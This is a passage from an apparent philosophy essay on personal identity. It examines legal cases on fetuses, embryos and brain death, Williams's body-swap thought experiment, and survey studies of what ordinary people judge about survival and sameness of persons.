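The common law of England and the United States traditionally counted a killing as homicide only if the victim had been born alive. In 1969 a Californian named Robert Keeler attacked his pregnant former wife, and the fetus, which was old enough to survive outside the womb, was stillborn with a fractured skull. The Supreme Court of California ruled in 1970 that he could not be tried for murder. Legislators soon changed the statute to cover the killing of "a human being, or a fetus". The vote changed nothing about ten-week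 fetuses themselves, and the new wording protected them without classifying them as human beings.

Under the second part of the born-alive rule, someone who injures a fetus may be guilty of homicide if the baby is born alive but later dies of the injury. This doesn't depend on the baby being the same individual as the fetus. Someone who hides a bomb with a very long timer can kill a person who was not yet conceived when he hid it. The law can therefore hold an attacker responsible without deciding when the victim began.

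The Alabama case concerned embryos a few days old. In 2020 a patient wandered into the storage area of a fertility clinic, picked up several frozen embryos and dropped them. The parents sued under an 1872 law about the wrongful death of a minor child. In February 2024 the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled that this law covers all unborn children, including embryos outside the womb. The court had to decide whether the word "child" in the statute applied to the embryos, whose existence nobody had denied.

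Alabama's homicide law defined a person as including an unborn child "in utero". A frozen embryo could therefore count as a child in a civil suit but not as a possible victim of homicide at the same time. If legal status settled whether someone existed, the embryo would have been both someone and not someone. In March 2024, after several clinics had stopped treating patients, legislators protected fertility clinics from suits and prosecutions over damaged embryos, but did not say whether an embryo is a child.

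These cases show that legal status can vary while everything else stays the same. They remove one argument for conventionalism, because a legislature can have many reasons for protecting something or declining to protect it, so variation between laws doesn't show that existence varies. They don't refute conventionalism itself. Strong conventionalists rely on attitudes more basic than statutes, and weak conventionalists can say that different laws concern different candidates.

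Merricks draws a similar distinction between what exists and what is useful to say. Suppose every plank of a ship has been replaced since Theseus owned it, and his heirs want it back. A court may have to decide whether it is "the same ship". If several objects are candidates for being the ship, the court could settle the question by convention without affecting how long any of them lasts. Merricks doesn't think we can safely treat people this way, because it matters to each of us whether we will really be there.

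### The Texas suit over testing

Annelise Camp, aged two, was on life support after drowning in a hotel pool on Memorial Day 2026. Within days, before doctors had made any diagnosis, her parents sued Texas Children's Hospital to stop it from testing her for brain death. *Houston family seeks more time for toddler hospitalized after Memorial Day drowning* (Belger, 2026) reported that they had obtained a temporary restraining order and were trying to move her to another hospital.

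Most such disputes begin after a diagnosis of brain death, according to *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (Ma, 2026). Once doctors in Texas declare a patient brain-dead, the hospital may withdraw life support. Steve Toth, a state representative who supported the family, said of brain death, "This is not settled science." In August the family said that Annelise had been removed from life support and had died (ABC13 Houston, *2-year-old who drowned on Memorial Day in Texas, leading to legal dispute*, 2026).

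Under Texas law, death occurs when the relevant functions cease. On that reading, a test for brain death can only reveal whether the patient has already died. But the statute also says that a patient on a ventilator is dead when the brain has irreversibly stopped "in the announced opinion of a physician", which might suggest that the doctor's declaration makes the patient dead. If it did, parents could keep a child alive by preventing the test.

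The parents still had a practical reason to resist the test, because the result could have allowed the hospital to turn off the ventilator. If brain-dead patients are living organisms, as Shewmon's evidence suggests, a declaration of brain death can lead to an organism's death in the same way as the queen's order, through what people do next.

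## What people's intuitions show

Arguments about Ruth have often relied on what people would say about a case. Olson appeals to the ordinary belief that we were once babies, and his opponents appeal to the belief that Ruth would go with her cerebrum. Philosophers long consulted mostly their own reactions and their colleagues', but over the past two decades some have joined psychologists in asking larger groups of people about such cases.

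### One operation described in two ways

Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970) gave philosophers their best-known reason to distrust these reactions. Suppose a machine swaps the information in Ruth's brain with the information in Anna's. Afterwards, the experimenter will give one of the women $100,000 and torture the other. Before the swap, he asks Ruth to choose, on purely selfish grounds, which treatment each body should get.

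Ruth chooses the money for Anna's body and the torture for her own, but the experimenter does the opposite. The woman in Anna's body then complains that she did not choose this, and she remembers making her choice to avoid torture. The natural conclusion is that Ruth is now in Anna's body and that she chose wisely but was unlucky.

Now suppose the experimenter tells Ruth, "You will be tortured tomorrow." He adds that by then she will have forgotten everything, including his warning, and will have someone else's memories. She still seems to have reason to be afraid, as in Williams's story of the scientist who replaces a mind before torturing the body. But the experimenter has described the same operation as before, leaving out most of what happens to Anna.

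Williams tested the idea that Anna makes the difference by building up to the swap in steps. Ruth's body will be tortured at the end of each:

1. Ruth loses all her memories.
2. Her character changes too.
3. She also acquires apparent memories, which are made up.
4. Her new character and apparent memories fit a real person, Anna.
5. They fit because the machine has copied them from Anna's brain, leaving Anna as she was.
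6. The machine also puts Ruth's character and memories into Anna.

What happens to Ruth's body and brain is the same in steps 5 and 6. If she should fear the torture at step 5, it is hard to see why something done to Anna should end her fear. Anyone who says that Ruth has moved to Anna's body by step 6 must deny that the woman left in Ruth's body is Ruth. That woman is the same at step 5, so she isn't Ruth there either, and nobody else at step 5 has a better claim to be Ruth. On this view, Ruth must have ceased to exist by step 5, although it is very hard to believe that amnesia alone ended her.

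If people give opposite verdicts on the same operation when it is described differently, at least one verdict is wrong or the two answer different questions. Williams was unsure what Ruth ought to choose. He also noticed that the argument that a person goes where their memories go describes the two people from the outside, while the argument that a person stays with their body is put in the first person. He thought philosophers tended to expect the reverse.

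### Asking people who are not philosophers

Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno turned this into an experiment in *Intuitions about personal identity*. Participants read about a patient whose doctors have to treat a brain infection with shocks. The treatment will permanently eliminate the patient's thoughts, memories and personality traits, and a series of painful injections will follow. Some participants read that this would happen to "you", and others to a man called Jerry. In an overview of this research, Shoemaker and Tobia report that 75 per cent said "you" would feel the pain and 72 per cent said Jerry would. Changing "you" to "Jerry" therefore made almost no difference.

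A more abstract question produced the opposite verdict from the injection story, in which the patient who feels the injections has none of the original memories. When Nichols and Bruno asked whether a future person could be you without any of your memories, over 80 per cent of participants said no. In answer to an open question about what survival requires, over 70 per cent mentioned psychological features such as memory or personality. Nichols and Bruno gave more weight to the abstract answers, partly because the injection story contains only one patient before and one after, which may lead participants to say they are the same person.

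*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2024) argues that the evidence for a psychological view was weaker than it looked. In one of the earlier experiments, surgeons moved a brain into a new body, and participants rated from 0 to 9 whether the patient was still the same person. The average rating was 5.95 if the memories survived and 4.09 if they didn't. The midpoint is 4.5, so the second group was, on average, close to undecided.

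Latham and colleagues ran the stories again in eight versions. These varied whether the brain moved to a new body or stayed where it was and had its contents wiped, whether the procedure succeeded or failed, and whether there were painful injections. In every version, most participants said that they would survive or would feel the pain. In a further experiment, the researchers added that no stream of consciousness would connect the patient's mental states before and after, and most participants still gave the same answer. Latham and colleagues conclude that people's verdicts are consistent after all. They suggest that people have a very undemanding idea of survival, perhaps one that a soul without memories or character could satisfy.

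There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The researchers excluded just over half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing comprehension questions, which left 733 in the first experiment and 1,109 in the later ones. They say that other online studies lose similar proportions. The more serious problem is that the question "Do you survive the procedure?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks whether a patient survived an operation usually wants to know whether the patient is alive afterwards, so participants could answer yes without considering whether the living patient is the same person who went in.

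A later experiment comes closer to the right question. Latham and colleagues gave the post-operation patient a separate name and asked participants whether they *were* that patient. A clear majority of the 392 people, 62.5 per cent, said yes, but more than a third disagreed.

### "She's not the same person"

A friend who says Ruth is no longer the person she used to be is talking about her character. Participants in an experiment who choose "different person" may also be talking about character.

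In one of the best-known studies, published in 2014, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine pills that each change one part of someone's mind. Participants rated the result from 0 per cent ("they're the same person as before") to 100 per cent ("they're completely different now"). Changes to morality produced the highest ratings, ahead of changes to personality, memory, desires and perception. Strohminger and Nichols concluded that people treat moral traits as the most important part of identity. But Shoemaker and Tobia point out that it is natural to read a percentage scale like this as a measure of how much someone has changed, rather than of whether they are still the same person.

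In a 2015 study, Kevin Tobia tried to keep participants from confusing a person who has changed with a new person. He used a story based on Phineas Gage, the railroad foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his head in 1848. In one version, a kind man becomes cruel after the accident, and in another, a cruel man becomes kind. Tobia then described two people who disagree about what happened. Art thinks one man has changed, while Bart thinks the original Phineas died and someone else now exists. Participants were more inclined to agree with Art if Phineas had become kind than if he had become cruel.

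No major theory of persistence predicts this, since the amount of change is the same in both directions. Research on the "true self" may explain it. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to think of others as good deep down, so becoming cruel may look like losing one's real self. Researchers have since found the same asymmetry in judgements about bands, conferences and scientific papers, which suggests that the effect is weak evidence about the persistence of human beings in particular.

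In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues added a simpler question to both experiments: how many people does the story describe, not counting the doctors, Art or Bart? They gave 268 people Tobia's story and 171 people a story from Strohminger and Nichols about Jim, an accountant who receives new brain tissue after a car accident. The middle column shows how far participants agreed with Bart, or disagreed that the patient was "still Jim".

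| What happens | Average answer, from 1 (same) to 7 (different) | Counted one person |
|---|---|---|
| Phineas becomes kind | 2.65 | 93.1% |
| Phineas becomes cruel | 3.32 | 92.0% |
| Jim thinks and acts as before | 1.93 | 86.0% |
| Jim has no memories | 2.73 | 90.9% |
| Jim has no moral conscience | 3.22 | 93.2% |

The answers in the middle column vary with the kind of change, but the counts differ by no more than chance would produce. In both stories, participants also agreed that the man after the accident had the same birthplace as the original man. People seem to have been using "the same person" and "still Jim" to talk about something other than numerical identity.

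A defender of psychological continuity could reply that participants were counting human bodies, which would also explain the answers about birthplace. These patients also keep much of their psychology. Phineas presumably still has his memories, and Jim thinks and acts as he did before, apart from his memory loss. The counts are therefore evidence against a theory on which only memory matters, but not against Parfit's broader theory.

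English uses "same" for both qualitative and numerical sameness, but Lithuanian has separate expressions for them. In *Which kind of sameness?*, Dranseika, Nichols and Strohminger used these expressions to ask participants about people whose moral capacities had changed. Participants judged such a person to be dramatically different but numerically the same. This result is especially persuasive because Nichols and Strohminger ran the earlier study that others criticized for confusing the two.

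*Not the same same* (2022) reports four studies, with 2,446 participants in total, that used simple examples about objects to explain the two senses of "same". The earlier results again proved to be about similarity. But when a person's entire brain or soul was replaced with someone else's, most participants said the result was no longer the same individual, although a substantial minority disagreed. So people do have views about numerical identity, and they don't always say that the person survives. The majority answer about brains fits McMahan's view, but it also fits van Inwagen's version of animalism, on which you would go with your whole brain. To separate those two views, researchers would have to ask about the cerebrum alone.

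The abstract question about memory, which asked what it would take for "some person in the future" to be you, is ambiguous in another way. Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika argue in *Folk concepts of person and identity* that people separate being a person from being the same individual. Someone may think a patient is no longer a person, yet still regard her as the individual they used to know. Nichols and Bruno's question does not allow for that answer. Olson and Witt raised the same objection to the way philosophers usually ask about personal identity.

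Berniūnas and Dranseika also present evidence that people do not think psychological continuity is necessary for being a person or for being the same individual. Like Nichols and Bruno, they assumed that people's use of proper names shows what they think about identity. The results for Jim cast doubt on that assumption, because participants became less willing to call him "still Jim" but did not count a second person.

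### Less mind than the dead

In 2011, Kurt Gray, Annie Knickman and Daniel Wegner studied how much mind people attribute to patients like Ruth after her stroke. Participants read about David, who has a car accident and either recovers, dies or enters a persistent vegetative state. They then rated, from −3 to 3, whether David could remember his life, had feelings, knew right from wrong and so on. On average, they attributed less mind to the vegetative patient than to the dead man. The researchers explained this by an implicit belief in an afterlife, or in a mind separate from the body.

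Gomes, Parrott and Shepherd (2015), in *More Dead than Dead?*, suspected that the wording had affected participants' answers. In the original story, the accident destroys all of David's brain except the part that controls breathing, which almost implies that he has no mind. The questions also don't specify a time. Nobody asked whether Anna Karenina loves her son would say no on the grounds that she is dead by the end of the novel. Participants who read that David died may likewise have been describing him as he was when alive.

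Gomes and colleagues therefore added a version that says only that David is in a vegetative state and will never wake up. In a second study, they also began each statement with "After his death", "After his accident" or "After his recovery". The table gives the average ratings.

| Study | Recovered | Dead | Vegetative, brain destroyed | Vegetative, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray, Knickman and Wegner, first experiment | 1.77 | −0.29 | −1.73 | Not included |
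| Gomes and colleagues, no time stated | 2.08 | 0.43 | −1.50 | −0.23 |
| Gomes and colleagues, time stated | 2.25 | −1.70 | −2.12 | −1.68 |

Once the questions specified a time, participants gave the dead man and the patient in the neutral version almost the same rating. The puzzling result persisted only among the most religious third, who attributed more mind to the dead man than to the patient with the destroyed brain, which makes sense if they believe that souls live on.

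Neither team asked whether the patient was still David. A participant could deny that David has any thoughts or feelings and still believe, as most animalists do, that he is the man in the bed.

### Surveys about death and the beginning of life

Other researchers have asked about the boundaries more directly. *Death and organ procurement* (2004) reported a telephone survey of 1,351 randomly selected adults in Ohio. Most said that a patient whose brain had died was dead, but some said the same of a patient in a vegetative state, who is legally alive. Ivars Neiders and Vilius Dranseika later asked people in Latvia which criterion of death doctors should use, and the answers were divided among the death of the whole brain, the permanent loss of consciousness and the end of circulation. Philosophers are divided in a similar way, but people's views about which criterion doctors should use may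 not reflect their beliefs about when a person ceases to exist.

People who approve of taking organs from brain-dead patients may still think those patients are alive, so their approval doesn't reveal what they believe about death. In *Abandoning the dead donor rule?*, Nair-Collins, Green and Sutin (2015) asked 1,096 Americans about a donor in an irreversible coma who could not breathe unaided, and told them explicitly that removing the organs would cause the donor's death. Most accepted the removal anyway.

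Steven Jacobs surveyed academic biologists about when a human's life begins. The great majority of respondents endorsed statements placing the beginning at fertilization. But most of the biologists he contacted did not respond, and those with strong views about abortion may have been more likely to respond. Critics also object to the wording of the statements. A biologist could endorse them without taking sides between Ford and Grisez about the zygote's first division. The survey is good evidence of how biologists use the phrase "a human's life", but not of how they would answer the philosophical question.

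Philosophers disagree among themselves too. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a psychological view of personal identity was the most popular, ahead of biological views and the view that identity is a further fact, but it did not have a majority. These respondents had read the arguments, so their answers reflect more than intuition.

### Error, several concepts or convention

Some of the disagreement is probably error. If so, people's answers should depend on things irrelevant to survival, such as the wording of the question, and people should converge once they understand the question. This happened in the vegetative-state studies, and largely in the studies of moral change. It has not happened for cases in which surgeons wipe or replace an entire brain, where large minorities still disagree with the majority.

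In *How Many of Us are There?*, Tierney, Howard and colleagues think people use more than one concept of a persisting person. They quote Sider's suggestion that "ordinary thought contains two concepts of persisting persons", one tied to psychological traits and the other closer to the life of the organism. To test this, they told some participants that a person's core traits change a great deal around the end of college, and others that those traits remain stable.

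In one experiment, 182 participants imagined that they had cheated on an exam. If the cheating had happened a year earlier, those who had read that traits change thought they deserved less punishment than those who had read that traits are stable. If it had happened a week earlier, what they had read made no difference. In another experiment, 132 participants imagined a root canal in a week or in a year. They were less anxious about the root canal a year away, but reading that traits change had no detectable effect on their anxiety.

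Tierney and colleagues suggest that memory may explain the difference. People with severe amnesia can still know what their personality is like, so people seem to store knowledge of their traits separately from memories of particular events. But someone who remembers a childhood birthday takes it to have happened to *her*, however much her traits have changed since. Imagining a future pain may work the same way.

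The experiments show that punishment and fear depend on different things, but not that people have two concepts of identity. We can believe that someone deserves less punishment because she has reformed without thinking that she is a new individual. Olson already accepts that practical concerns can follow psychology while identity does not. Better evidence for two concepts would come from participants who clearly understood that the question was about numerical identity. The case would be strong if the same participant gave both answers about one patient, then said that the patient had survived in one sense but not in another. Sider's mourners at the casket talk like this, but researchers would need to find out whether people say it about existence or only about character.

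The remaining possibility is that the question has no answer until convention supplies one. To support this, researchers would need to find people who agree about all the facts and understand the question but still disagree about the answer, and whose answers vary with their communities' practices. Conventionalists who think our practices leave some cases open would also expect people to say those cases have no answer.

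Few of these experiments let participants say that the question has no answer. Latham and colleagues, for example, required a yes or a no. Parfit (1987) described a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. He thought most of us would see that there is nothing more to discover about whether it is the same club, but that we find this much harder to believe about ourselves. Researchers could test this by asking about both the club and a patient with a half-replaced brain, and including "there is no answer" as an option. If people chose it for the club but not for the patient, this would show that they don't regard their own survival as a matter of convention, though they might be mistaken.

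Miller (2024) proposes that a sentence such as "I will survive" expresses an attitude towards a future person rather than describing a fact. On this view, two people could disagree about survival without either being wrong. If Miller is right, people's answers should change with what they anticipate and care about, even when their beliefs about the facts stay the same. Surveys that record only whether people say someone would survive cannot detect this link.

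### Whether intuitions are evidence about existence

A survey asking whether whales are fish might show what people mean by "fish", but it would not show anything about whales. Similarly, a survey about Ruth can show how people use her name and the word "person", but we need a further reason to think it shows when she began or ended.

How strong that reason is depends on which view of persistence is correct:

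- If Ruth is an organism and the facts about her have nothing to do with us, people's verdicts are evidence only to the extent that they have some way of tracking those facts. People know a lot about growing up, falling ill and dying, so they may be reliable about those. Nobody has any experience of brain swaps.
- If several things share Ruth's place and our usage selects one of them, widespread and stable verdicts are good evidence about which one we call "Ruth". They are not evidence about how long any of the candidates lasts.
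- If our practices help to make persons, surveys matter even more. But researchers should then measure what people fear, plan for and feel guilty about, because on that view a verdict is less important than the attitudes behind it.

An argument for conventionalism is circular if it assumes that people's verdicts settle when a person begins and ends. An animalist also can't dismiss every intuition as merely reflecting how people use words and still treat "I was once a fetus" as a discovery.

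Some philosophers would give little weight to imaginary cases on any view. Mark Johnston rejected the "method of cases", according to a profile in *The ORB*. Nichols doubts thought experiments that ask what will happen to "me", because of how the mind handles the word "I". According to Omoge's *Imagination, Thought Experiments, and Personal Identity* (2023), Nichols thinks we might learn about the self only from cases that avoid the word. If imagining a pain from the inside makes it seem like mine no matter what has happened to my brain, Ruth's fear of the torture is poor evidence that she will be there to feel it.

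This weakens Williams's argument for staying with the body more than his argument for going with one's memories, which describes both women from the outside. But the swap story has its own weakness because, as Williams pointed out, the experimenter has arranged everything to make "they changed bodies" the obvious description. If the experimenter had stopped at step 5, or put Ruth's memories into two people, we would have been much less sure what to say.
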